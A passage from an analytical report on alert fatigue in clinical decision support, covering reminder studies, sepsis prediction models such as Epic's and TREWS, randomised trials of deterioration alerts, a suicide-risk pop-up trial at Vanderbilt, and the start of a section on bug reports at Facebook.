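At the favourable end of the confidence interval, extra reminders still produce a little more action. The data also fit a simpler explanation, that clinicians have time to act on a fixed number of reminders, however many appear. The total acted on would then stay at 0.60, and the response rate per reminder would drop by 25% with the fourth reminder and 20% with the fifth. Both figures lie within the interval. So the study can't show whether a fourth reminder reduces the total amount of recommended care or only changes which care the patient gets.

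*A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support* describes an alert that a hospital system redesigned. The alert then appeared 4.92 times per patient, up from 1.12, but staff clicked its link 0.67 times per patient both before and after the redesign. Clicks therefore fell from about 60 to 14 per 100 alerts. Because the acceptance rate is calculated per alert, it can fall sharply without any change in care.

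More basically, the New York figures don't establish the effect of adding a reminder. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians who received many reminders with others who received few, without experimentally changing the number. Clinicians with more reminders may have had patients for whom the advice was less suitable. Declining reminders may also lead to more of them. If a clinician declines a vaccine reminder and the patient stays unvaccinated, the reminder can return at the next visit. A clinician who declines more would then accumulate more reminders per visit, and more repeats, even if the number of reminders had no effect on anyone's decisions.

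Ancker and colleagues cite other research with mixed results. The 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found no relationship across studies between the number of drug alerts and the override rate, and a later study by Bryant and colleagues also found none. In another study, experts reviewed patient charts to identify inappropriate overrides of drug-interaction alerts. The only factor they could link to these overrides was the number of less important alerts that had arrived at the same time. That study carries particular weight because it examined wrong decisions rather than dismissals in general.

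### Competing alerts and recent exposure at UCLA

In *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses*, Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022) followed a depression alert at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) health system as other alerts appeared around it. Patients at many of the system's clinics filled in a standard questionnaire before seeing the doctor. If the score suggested at least mild depression, a passive alert appeared in the record the doctor saw. The doctor could click once to add a diagnosis, open further guidance or confirm a next step, such as starting treatment or noting that the patient was already receiving it. The researchers counted any of these clicks as a response.

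The alert appeared at 55,649 visits with 418 doctors between September 2017 and February 2021. At first, doctors responded to it in 50% to 60% of visits each month. In June 2019, the average number of other reminders at these visits doubled from 0.6 to 1.2, and the response rate then fell slowly over many months. The decline began before a major software upgrade that November and California's Covid-19 shutdown in March 2020.

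Murad and colleagues separated the effect of the number of competing alerts during the visit from the effect of the total number of alerts the doctor had seen in the previous 90 days. Neither count included drug alerts. The table gives response rates adjusted for differences among doctors and among patients.

| Competing alerts in the visit | Response rate | Alerts seen in the previous 90 days | Response rate |
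|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | Fewer than 125 | 39.3% |
| 1 | 30.8% | 125 to 333 | 42.0% |
| 2 | 30.6% | 334 to 720 | 31.5% |
| 3 or more | 29.7% | More than 720 | 19.8% |

These are estimates for a typical doctor. The monthly figures are higher, probably because doctors who saw many of these patients responded more often.

Competition within the visit had a modest effect, and nearly all of it came with the first competing alert. The response rate with three or more competing alerts was only about a sixth lower than with none, whereas a drop of 30% per alert would have lowered it by two-thirds. The method may be one reason the effect was much larger in New York than at UCLA. When Murad and colleagues compared each doctor's visits only with that doctor's other visits, their results barely changed. Stable differences between doctors therefore can't explain the UCLA effect, but they may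 explain part of the New York one. The settings also differed, since the New York clinicians received more reminders and theirs interrupted their work.

Doctors' recent exposure mattered more. Those who had seen over 720 alerts in 90 days, or more than eight a day, responded half as often as those who had seen fewer than 125. Competing alerts clearly reduced responses only among doctors in the two middle exposure groups, where three or more competing alerts lowered the odds of a response by 30% in one group and 44% in the other. Murad and colleagues suggest that doctors with little recent exposure had attention to spare, and that those with the most were already responding as rarely as they ever would. The second suggestion is doubtful, because a response rate near 20% can still fall a long way, unlike drug-alert acceptance in New York, which was below 1%.

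The exposure result may reflect the desensitisation that Ancker and colleagues did not find, but it could also have other causes. Doctors' exposure rose in the later part of the study, and the model's listed adjustments do not include the date. Anything else that changed over those months could therefore contribute, including how long the depression alert had been in use. Exposure also depends on how many patients a doctor sees, so it partly measures how busy the doctor was over the previous three months. And the response rate was slightly higher in the second group than in the first, which steady desensitisation wouldn't produce.

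Doctors who did not click a response to an alert were not always neglecting the patient. Psychiatrists responded to only 7.8% of the alerts, presumably because they were already treating the patient's depression and had little need for the buttons. Doctors also responded more often when the questionnaire score was higher, which suggests that many were still reading the alerts and using the information in them.

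### Declining response over weeks and minutes

Alerts that asked doctors to refer patients to a clinical trial provide clearer evidence of a decline over time. Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, followed 178 physicians for 36 weeks. Doctors responded to about half of the alerts at first and to about 35% at the end. Ancker and colleagues describe the decline as 2.7% per week, but Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* gives 2.7% every two weeks. The second figure fits the data better. Over 36 weeks, a 2.7% drop every two weeks would take a rate of 50% to about 31%, while a weekly drop would take it to 19%, well below the observed range of 30% to 40%.

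Overload is an unlikely cause of this decline, since Fierce Healthcare reports 907 alerts in all, or about five per doctor over eight months. Five alerts are also very few to cause desensitisation, at least compared with the thousands of reminders that New York clinicians received. The supply of suitable patients may have mattered more. According to the trade publication Health Data Management, the share of alerts that led to a referral fell from about 33% to 9%, a much steeper decline than in responses. Doctors were still answering but found fewer patients to refer, perhaps because they had referred the obvious candidates early on. Later alerts would then have been less useful, and a lower response reasonable.

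An experiment can avoid some of these ambiguities by controlling how many alerts people see. In *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*, Baysari, Zheng and colleagues (2020) asked 127 university students to enter prescriptions for fictional patients using real hospital software. None had prescribed with such a system before. The students believed they were testing how easy the software was to use, and the researchers told them to work quickly.

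In the first phase, each student entered 60 orders. The groups differed in how many of these orders triggered an alert (10%, 50% or 80%) and in whether most of the alerts were relevant or irrelevant. In the second phase, everyone entered the same 20 orders and saw the same ten alerts, half of them relevant. The researchers analysed only the second phase, so any difference between the groups had to come from what the students had seen in the first.

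| Share of earlier orders with an alert | Median time an alert stayed open | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.6 seconds | 86.7% |
| 50% | 10.8 seconds | 91.1% |
| 80% | 10.2 seconds | 86.2% |

Students who had seen more alerts closed them about a third faster, and the relevance of the earlier alerts made no difference. Baysari and colleagues think the students learned that reading was unnecessary, because overriding was the quickest way to finish and nobody told them whether their responses were right. Doctors rarely get such feedback either.

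The accuracy figures complicate this explanation. Students who read for ten seconds were right about as often as those who read for 15, and the small differences in the table could be due to chance. The faster readers may have learned where to look. The group that had seen 48 alerts was hardly faster than the group that had seen 30, so most of the change had happened by 30 alerts. The students' one consistent mistake was letting through orders they should have cancelled. In every group, they were much more likely to be right when the correct response was to override the alert.

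The experiment shows that exposure can shorten reading time even when everyone has the same current task, but not that faster reading harms patients. The students had little clinical knowledge, the alerts were simple, and the instruction sheets contained everything needed to judge them. Baysari and colleagues cite records from a US children's hospital that show a similar pattern among working clinicians. Alerts that appeared often stayed open for a median of 7 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for those that appeared only once.

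### How general practitioners describe the choice

Click records don't show why a doctor left a reminder unanswered. *Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care* (Litchfield, 2025) reviewed nine studies, five from the UK, in which general practitioners (GPs) described their experience of alerts. One GP described the screen as "a box here, a box there, a box everywhere, and you don't see everything". Another compared a pop-up to somebody bursting through the door during a consultation.

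The account closest to the time-budget rule came from a study of stroke prevention. A doctor described having six or seven reminders for a patient and working through three or four. The next one, about anticoagulation (treatment that prevents blood clots), would take another five or ten minutes, "so you leave it". The doctor had noticed the reminder and apparently understood it, but left it because of the time already spent on the others and the time it would take.

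Whether that was a mistake depends on the benefit per minute. A ten-minute discussion that might prevent a stroke can be worth more than several one-minute tasks, and a doctor who does the quick ones first may never get to it. The doctor may also have planned to have that discussion at the next visit. Click records would show the reminder as overridden in either case. Reordering the alerts might help, but the doctor would still have needed ten minutes for the discussion.

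The same doctors also valued reminders, which makes it hard to decide which ones to remove. One said that a patient with diabetes may need 17 different things, and that it helps to be reminded of the two or three the doctor has missed. Another thought that even an alert dismissed at once had made the doctor think for a moment. The interviews come from doctors willing to talk about these systems and can't show how common each view is. They do suggest that doctors can feel overwhelmed by the number of reminders and still want to keep many of them.

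### Removing alerts that staff decline

Repeated alerts are an obvious place to start cutting. In the New York records, clinicians who had overridden a drug alert overrode it again for the same patient that year 99.9% of the time, so hiding the repeats would have lost about one acceptance per 1,000 alerts hidden. For reminders the figure was 87.9%, which means that clinicians accepted about one repeat in eight after first declining. Some of those were probably vaccines or tests that the patient agreed to at a later visit, and a hospital that silenced every declined reminder for a year would miss them.

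Murad and colleagues suggest a more flexible approach, in which the system holds back low-priority alerts when showing them would reduce responses to more important ones. Someone must decide which alerts have low priority. Experts can do this by hand, but a large hospital has more combinations of alerts, departments and patients than they can review.

Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, used staff responses to try to identify unnecessary alerts at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Their data covered 2,991,823 appearances of 139 alerts in 2019 and 2020, of which staff accepted 12.3%. The researchers trained models to predict whether someone would accept an alert, based on the patient's record and the circumstances. When given a randomly chosen accepted alert and a randomly chosen declined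 one, the best model ranked the accepted alert as more likely to be accepted about 92% of the time.

Liu and colleagues then extracted simple rules from the models' predictions. In an example from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, staff are less likely to accept a breast-cancer screening alert if the patient is in hospice care. Each rule became a suggestion, in this case to stop showing the alert for hospice patients. After filtering out weak rules, the researchers had 1,727 suggestions. They compared these with the hospital's log of changes to its alerts and asked clinicians about others.

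The comparison confirmed 96 suggestions as helpful. Of these, 76 fully or partly matched changes that the hospital had made itself, and clinicians endorsed the other 20. The 96 suggestions together would have removed 278,807 alerts, or 9.3% of the total. The remaining suggestions were not necessarily wrong, because by 2023 the hospital had retired the alerts behind 425 of them, and another 277 concerned situations in which the alerts no longer appeared.

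Two alerts accounted for 92% of the reduction. One asked staff to confirm that a patient in transit had reached a bed, and the other asked them to complete the list of drugs a patient took at home before admission. Removing these saves clicks on the wards but would do little for a family doctor with six reminders on the screen. Cutting every type of alert by 9.3% would also have only a small effect in primary care. A clinic like those in New York, with 3.2 reminders per visit, would have 0.3 fewer per visit. If the association Ancker and colleagues found were entirely causal, the acceptance rate would rise from 20% to about 22%.

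Liu and colleagues also calculate that acceptance of the bed alert would rise from 25% to 38%, but this does not mean that more staff would follow it. The calculation removes alerts that staff had declined and leaves the number of acceptances almost unchanged, at roughly 99,000. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. The acceptance rate doubled, from 7% to 14%, but it would also have doubled if half the alerts had disappeared and pharmacists had accepted the same ones as before. Neither result shows that people paid more attention to the remaining alerts.

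The study was retrospective, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the effects on patients and on doctors' behaviour remain unknown, although Vanderbilt's announcement described the cut as "maintaining patient safety". In a test, the team's earlier model could have suppressed 54.1% of drug alerts while hiding only 0.9% of those that staff had accepted. But the model gave no reasons that an expert could check, and the team judged its safety by which alerts staff had accepted, even though staff can accept or reject alerts wrongly.

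Clinicians at Vanderbilt found this problem when they reviewed the rules. One alert told staff that a patient had screened positive for suicidal thoughts and needed an immediate assessment. Because people logged in under a psychiatric consultation department seldom accepted it, the model produced a suggestion to stop showing it to them. The clinicians rejected the suggestion because the login department had no bearing on whether the patient was in danger. They thought the staff might need retraining instead.

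## Sepsis predictions on hospital wards

Drug warnings and reminders are based on information a doctor can look up, such as a listed allergy or an overdue blood test. An early-warning model instead predicts that a patient's condition is about to worsen. Many of these models look for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

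### From a score to an alert

Older sepsis alerts follow a simple rule, such as firing when a patient's temperature and heart rate are both outside set limits. A learned model instead calculates risk from test results, vital signs, diagnoses and drugs, using weights learned from the records of past patients, some of whom had sepsis. On the ward, it recalculates every patient's risk as new data arrive.

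The system sends an alert only when the score crosses a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more cases but produces more false alerts. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, who developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), chose a threshold for each hospital that would have caught 80% of its past sepsis cases.

A model that scores patients frequently can produce many false alerts on a ward even if each score is rarely wrong. Suppose it scores each patient every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day, and each score for a patient without sepsis has a 0.1% chance of crossing the alert threshold. If the scores were independent, 1 − 0.999⁹⁶, or about 9%, of these patients would trigger at least one false alert a day. The real share would be lower because a patient's successive scores are usually similar.

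Predictions are also harder to check than drug warnings. A doctor who goes to the bedside may find a patient with no fever and normal blood pressure, which could mean that the alert is false or that it is early. The doctor may have to come back hours later to find out. Earlier alerts are more useful if true, but there is less evidence to confirm them. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, the developers of TREWS responded to clinicians' feedback by making the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. They accepted a shorter warning time so that clinicians would have something to see.

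### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hundreds of US hospitals have adopted a sepsis model made by Epic, a supplier of health-record software. Epic developed the first version on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested that version on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays.

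In pairs of one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model gave the higher score to the patient with sepsis 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. It flagged 18% of the stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. In 1,000 stays, it would flag 180 patients and find about 23 of the 70 with sepsis, so staff would have to check about eight patients for each case found. Flagging 180 patients at random would find about 13 cases.

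Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false alerts, would suit attending physicians and nurses. A higher threshold would interrupt them less often, but it can't find more cases, and the model was already missing most of them. Epic and the researchers also defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but objected that it defined sepsis using billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

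The timing of an alert matters because a model can look accurate by detecting what doctors already suspect. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that the Epic model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall. The figure fell to 63% when the model used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. A doctor who orders a blood culture is already thinking about infection and learns little from a later alert. The commentary also says staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. If many of those alerts arrived after treatment had begun, ignoring them may have done patients little harm.

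The number of alerts can also change suddenly even when no one changes the threshold. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the weeks before and after each health system's first Covid-19 case. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients three weeks after that case than three weeks before it, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained that there were too many.

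Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many healthier patients from the wards. This alone would raise the share of patients with alerts but not the number of alerts, so the remaining and newly admitted patients must have triggered more of them. The researchers did not measure the alerts' accuracy, which may even have improved, since sicker patients are more likely to have a real problem. But the staff who received the alerts were also busier.

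Epic released a second version of the model in November 2022. Each hospital trains it on its own patients, using a stricter definition of sepsis that requires organ dysfunction. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The new version ranked patients correctly 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the health system, far more often than the first version had in Michigan.

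Even so, most of its alerts are false. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found that, at one threshold, the new version caught 62% of sepsis cases but only 14.5% of its alerts were true, or about six false alerts for each true one. The comparison with the Michigan study is rough because the hospitals and definitions differ, but it suggests that the newer model finds many more cases without making each alert much more likely to be true.

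### How clinicians answered TREWS

Clinicians responded to far more of the TREWS alerts. The system screened 469,419 patient encounters at five Johns Hopkins hospitals between April 2018 and March 2020 and raised 31,591 alerts. Each alert appeared as an icon in the clinician's patient list and did not interrupt other work. Clicking the icon opened a page that showed the reasons for the alert, where the clinician could record whether the patient had sepsis. Doctors and other senior clinicians answered 73% of all alerts within three hours and 89% eventually.

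The 89% includes alerts that clinicians answered "no", so it is not an acceptance rate. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they answered, or about 34% of all alerts. If unanswered alerts count as overrides, as they do in most research on drug warnings, the override rate was 66%. That is within the usual range for drug warnings, but clinicians recorded a judgement about the patient in most of these overrides.

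The researchers later used the hospitals' records to identify which patients had sepsis. Their counts allow an approximate comparison with the clinicians' answers.

| Clinician's answer | Sepsis in the later review | No sepsis in the later review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 5,388 | 5,256 | 10,644 |
| Dismissed | about 2,200 | about 15,400 | 17,599 |

By this standard, nearly nine in ten dismissals were right, but clinicians dismissed 29% of the alerts for patients who had sepsis. They were more likely to make this mistake when key symptoms were absent, when the patient was very ill in other ways, and during evening or night shifts. Predictions may be most useful for patients with unusual symptoms, since doctors would probably recognise the obvious cases anyway.

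The later review probably overstates how often the dismissals were correct. Its criteria for sepsis required both organ dysfunction and an order showing that someone suspected an infection. If a doctor wrongly dismissed an alert and nobody ordered a test or treatment, the patient could not count as a sepsis case, and the dismissal would look correct.

About half of the confirmations were for patients who, according to the review, did not have sepsis. Some of these confirmations may reflect disagreement about what counts as sepsis, which has no settled definition. Others may reflect automation bias, and some of these patients may have received antibiotics they did not need. The developers acknowledged that they had no measure of excess prescribing. Independent evaluations are also desirable because Johns Hopkins and some of the researchers receive revenue from Bayesian Health, which licenses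 the technology.

### Whether prompt confirmation saved lives

The best-known result for TREWS is lower mortality among sepsis patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed within three hours. Their mortality was 18.7% lower than that of patients whose alerts did not get this prompt response, according to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*. This is a relative difference, so the two groups' death rates differed by less than 18.7 percentage points.

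Clinicians chose which alerts to confirm promptly, and they may have been quicker to confirm those for patients who were going to do better anyway. The invented example below, in which confirming an alert has no effect on survival, shows how much this could matter. Of 1,000 sepsis patients with alerts, half are clear cases, and 10% of them die. The other half have illnesses that obscure the sepsis, and 20% of them die. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the clear cases and 50% of the obscured ones.

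| Patients | Confirmed promptly | Deaths | Not confirmed promptly | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 clear cases | 400 | 40 | 100 | 10 |
| 500 obscured cases | 250 | 50 | 250 | 50 |
| Total | 650 | 90 (13.8%) | 350 | 60 (17.1%) |

Mortality is 19% lower among the confirmed patients, about the same as the TREWS result, even though the alerts saved no one. Researchers can remove this bias by adjustment if they know which cases are clear and which are obscured. Comparing clear cases only with clear cases, and obscured cases only with obscured ones, would show no difference in mortality.

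AMA's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* reports that the TREWS researchers adjusted for how patients presented and how ill they were. That should remove much of the bias in the example, but only as far as the records capture what doctors noticed. A nurse may see that a patient looks grey and confused long before anyone records it. Bias from staffing may also remain. Freethink notes that patients who waited more than three hours may have had a smaller or overwhelmed care team, which could have affected their survival with or without an alert. Roy Adams, one of the researchers, told Freethink that the team had tried to control for as many factors as possible, but the researchers describe the result as an association.

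Antibiotic timing is a more direct test. Among 3,775 sepsis patients, the first antibiotic order came a median of 1.85 hours sooner, after adjustment, when clinicians promptly confirmed the alert than when they dismissed it or left it unanswered. Some of this gap is inherent in the comparison, because doctors usually order antibiotics after recording that a patient has sepsis but not after dismissing the diagnosis.

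A second comparison avoids that problem by grouping all prompt answers together, whether the clinician confirmed or dismissed the alert. Patients whose alerts were answered promptly had antibiotics ordered 1.12 hours sooner (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.30). This is better evidence that looking at the alert speeds up treatment. The difference could still partly reflect attentive or less busy teams, who do everything faster, including answering alerts. The analysis also left out patients who received no antibiotics within 24 hours, who may include the most serious missed cases.

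Even if the 18.7% difference were entirely causal, it would not measure the benefit of installing TREWS, because both groups had alerts and the comparison covers only what happened after them. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system needs to know how patients fare with and without it.

The same weakness affects a more recent Korean trial of a model that predicts cardiac arrest on general wards. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) grouped 2,906 patients with alerts by what clinicians did next. Clinicians reassessed or treated 1,409 of them within 24 hours, and 1.06% of this group (about 15 patients) had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% of the rest (about 31 patients).

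Timing adds a further source of bias. Patients can join the first group only if they don't go into cardiac arrest before someone reassesses them. A patient who arrests 20 minutes after the alert, before anyone arrives, is counted in the other group. Unless the analysis corrects for this, the response will look protective even if it has no effect.

### What made clinicians respond

A lower rate of false alerts probably helped TREWS. About a quarter of its alerts were for patients whom the later review judged to have sepsis, compared with roughly one in eight flagged stays for Epic's first model in Michigan. Albert Wu, a co-author of the TREWS research, told the AMA that most earlier systems had been wrong much more often than right and that "those false alarms undermine confidence". But three in four TREWS alerts were still false by that review, so precision alone is unlikely to explain why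 clinicians answered nearly all of them.

The answer page may have mattered as much. Clinicians could agree or disagree with an alert in the same place, and doctors could answer the question after seeing the patient. Nurses could also screen an alert first and pass it on if they found signs of infection or confusion, which spared doctors some of the checking. Before launch, the developers had visited each hospital to explain the system and recruit clinicians to champion it. These features were introduced together, and nobody tested them separately. The 2026 commentary gives much of the credit to designing TREWS with clinicians, but accepts that it differed from Epic's model in several other ways.

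In the records, clinicians in emergency departments were 22% more likely than others to answer promptly, and so were clinicians who had recently used the tool. Desensitisation would have made recent users less likely to do so. Perhaps practice made the tool easier to use or showed clinicians that it was sometimes right. But clinicians who like the tool are likely to have used it recently and to use it again, so the association does not show that training everyone would have the same effect.

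Clinicians were less likely to answer promptly when their unit had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours, which is consistent with cognitive overload. The number of new admissions, a rough measure of how busy they were, made no clear difference. The number of alerts was also the better predictor in the New York clinics.

### Trials that compare patients with and without alerts

A randomised trial can avoid the selection problem by deciding in advance who gets the alerts, regardless of how clinicians respond. Trials usually randomise whole wards, because doctors who see alerts for some patients may change how they treat the others. In a stepped-wedge trial, every ward eventually gets the system, in random order. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* describes such a design for sepsis alerts on 45 wards in five hospitals. The software calculates alerts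 for the control wards but hides them, so researchers can tell which control patients would have had one.

The largest benefit among the recent trials came from CONCERN, a system that uses machine learning to detect when nurses are watching a patient more closely than usual, based on patterns in what they write in the record. The trial covered about 60,000 admissions to 74 hospital units. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% of patients died in hospital in the units with the system, compared with 0.95% in the others, a difference of one death for every 250 patients.

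CONCERN deliberately uses clinical suspicion, which undermined Epic's first model. An alert based on a doctor's own suspicion is redundant, but one based on a nurse's worry may give the doctor new information. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, a team member says the aim is to make nurses' instincts visible to everyone caring for the patient. The result needs to be replicated elsewhere, especially since other trials have found much smaller effects.

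One of these took place on an 85-bed heart ward at a US academic hospital. In *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026) assigned 10,422 patient visits to beds with or without a display of the patient's changing risk. They trained the staff but required no particular response to the display. The display made no difference to the main outcome, which combined deaths with emergencies such as cardiac arrest and unplanned transfer to intensive care.

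Keim-Malpass and colleagues report that clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with displays during the trial, and tended to move sicker patients into them. The analysis stopped counting patients once they moved, so it lost many of those the display might have helped most. The trial therefore can't rule out a benefit. The moves also suggest that clinicians valued the display, even though it did not measurably help patients.

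A trial by Scott and colleagues tested a visible alert for septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, and randomised the order in which sites switched it on. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026) reports that 39.0% of patients in one group and 38.9% in the other received the early treatment that the trial measured. Patients did not receive antibiotics any sooner with the alert. These outcomes reflect clinicians' response more directly than mortality does, and the trial found essentially no response to the alert.

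*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) reports two randomised trials in emergency departments in which alerts led to faster treatment. In a Thai hospital, a real-time alert raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median time to antibiotics was already short and fell by only four minutes, to 46. The other trial, with 598 patients, combined a flag in the patient's record with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent 1.6 more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks.

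The pharmacist may have been the important part, because the message gave a second person a reason to act. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) studied a similar arrangement, in which a high score on Epic's general deterioration model led a nurse and a doctor to meet about the patient. It compared patients just above the threshold with patients just below it. These patients should be nearly alike, so a sharp difference in their outcomes probably comes from the alert and the meeting. Patients just above the threshold were 10.4 percentage points less likely to need more intensive care. The method can't estimate the effect on patients with much higher scores, or separate the effect of the alert from that of the meeting.

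Eleven hospitals in New Jersey sent alerts from the same Epic model to rapid response teams, specialist staff who go to patients in trouble. *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026) reports that the death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The raw figures imply a 24% drop in the odds of death, but adjusting for patients' risk reduced this to 18%, so some of the improvement came from patients being less sick to begin with. Because the study was not randomised, differences that the adjustment missed could account for more of it.

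These studies suggest that giving a named person a task works better than putting a score on a screen and hoping that someone acts, but they are too few and too varied to settle the question. Many trials also do not record what staff did with each alert. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026), which covers a staggered rollout in Korean hospitals, reports that staff were not tracked to see whether they saw the alerts or followed the advice. When a trial without those records finds no benefit, the predictions may have been poor, staff may have ignored good ones, or prompt treatment may not have helped. A better model would help only in the first case, and a different way of delivering alerts only in the second.

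## Suicide-risk prompts and bug reports: the effect of form and timing

Researchers can isolate the effect of an alert's delivery by keeping the monitor's findings the same and changing only how people receive them. A trial at Vanderbilt University Medical Center (VUMC) did this with warnings about suicide risk. Facebook made a similar change, though not as an experiment, when it moved bug reports to a different point in its programmers' work.

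### A pop-up or a label

Some neurology patients, such as people with Huntington's disease, have a raised risk of suicide, but neurology clinics do not always ask about it. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a statistical model could prompt clinicians to ask.

The model was trained on the records of 3,250 VUMC patients with a confirmed suicide attempt and 12,695 without one, according to *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning*. It uses age, sex, race, diagnoses, drugs, past visits and neighbourhood deprivation. From 2019 it calculated risks at the start of routine visits without alerting anyone, so that researchers could check its accuracy first.

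The trial ran in three clinics from August 2022 to February 2023. The model scored patients as they checked in and flagged the 596 of 7,732 visits for which it estimated at least a 2% chance of a suicide attempt within 30 days. For about half of the flagged visits, chosen at random, a window popped up in the patient's record. For the others, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in a panel summarising the patient's details, and the same window opened only if the clinician hovered over them. The pop-up group had the label too, so the groups differed only in whether the window opened automatically.

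| | Pop-up and label | Label only |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to screen | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Clinician also documented the screening | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

Screening meant assessing the patient's suicide risk in person, with a standard questionnaire or another method. The share of visits with a decision to screen was about 11 times as high with the pop-up. The 18-fold difference that Walsh and colleagues describe is an odds ratio (17.7, 95% confidence interval 6.4 to 48.8).

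Clinicians recorded a decision in the alert window for 42% of the pop-ups, but documented an assessment after only about half of those decisions. Some may have asked the questions without writing down the answers, while others may have postponed the conversation. VUMC's (2025) announcement wrongly described the 42% as the share of alerts that led doctors to conduct assessments.

A year earlier, with no alert of either kind, clinicians in the same clinics had documented an assessment in 8% of visits by patients with similar predicted risk. The pop-up nearly tripled that rate, while the label seems to have halved it. A label is unlikely to stop clinicians from asking about suicide, so the comparison is probably flawed. Every assessment reported in the trial followed a decision recorded through the alert, whereas the earlier figure covered any assessment in the notes. The trial's figures may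 therefore leave out clinicians who asked about suicide without using the alert. Because the software randomised visits, the same clinician could also see both versions, and some may have taken the absence of a pop-up as a sign that a patient was safe.

### Rare interruptions and rare outcomes

The 71 clinicians in the trial saw an average of four of these pop-ups each in six months. At UCLA, doctors in the group with the least exposure saw up to 125 alerts in 90 days. The Vanderbilt result therefore describes how clinicians respond to a rare interruption, but other services would have good reason to copy the approach. If ten services each interrupted 8% of visits, independently of one another, 57% of visits would have at least one pop-up. Clinicians would then have to divide their time among the pop-ups, and it is unclear from the trial how much of the advantage would remain. Walsh and colleagues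 name alert fatigue as the main drawback of interrupting.

The trial also cannot show whether screening helped patients. Neither group had any recorded suicide attempts, suicidal thoughts or psychiatric admissions in the 30 days after the visits. If 0.5% of flagged patients would attempt suicide within 30 days and the pop-up halved that rate, a trial would need roughly 9,400 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. These clinics found 561 such patients in six months.

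No attempts were recorded, which also raises doubts about the scores. The average predicted risk was a little over 3%, which would mean about 19 attempts among 561 patients. Some patients may have gone to other hospitals after an attempt, but the model probably overestimated the risk in these clinics. *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* (Walsh, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) had followed 77,973 patients and found that accuracy varied between settings, so the model needed recalibration before use in a new one. A model can still rank patients usefully when its percentages are too high. But clinicians declined the pop-up in 58% of visits and may often have been right to do so, though no expert panel judged their decisions.

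Interruptive alerts do not always work better than passive ones. *Learnings from Implementation Strategies to Improve Lipid Management* describes a trial with 82 US cardiologists in which neither active nor passive prompts changed how often they prescribed statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Cardiologists already know about statins, whereas a neurologist treating a tremor may not be thinking about suicide, so the Vanderbilt prompt may have been more informative. Passive alerts can also succeed, as the TREWS sepsis icons did, although their format was only one of several possible reasons.

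A pop-up can also appear at a bad moment. In interviews with Newton and colleagues, junior doctors said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart. One explained, "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal", and an alert about updating the patient's resuscitation status was unrelated to it.

### Bug reports overnight and during review

Facebook's experience with Infer suggests that the timing of bug reports can matter a lot. Infer is a static analyser, a program that looks for faults in other programs without running them. For example, it can find code that might crash an app by trying to use a value that doesn't exist. In OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, Infer traced one such fault through 61 steps across several parts of the code. A person reading only the faulty line would have little chance of noticing it.

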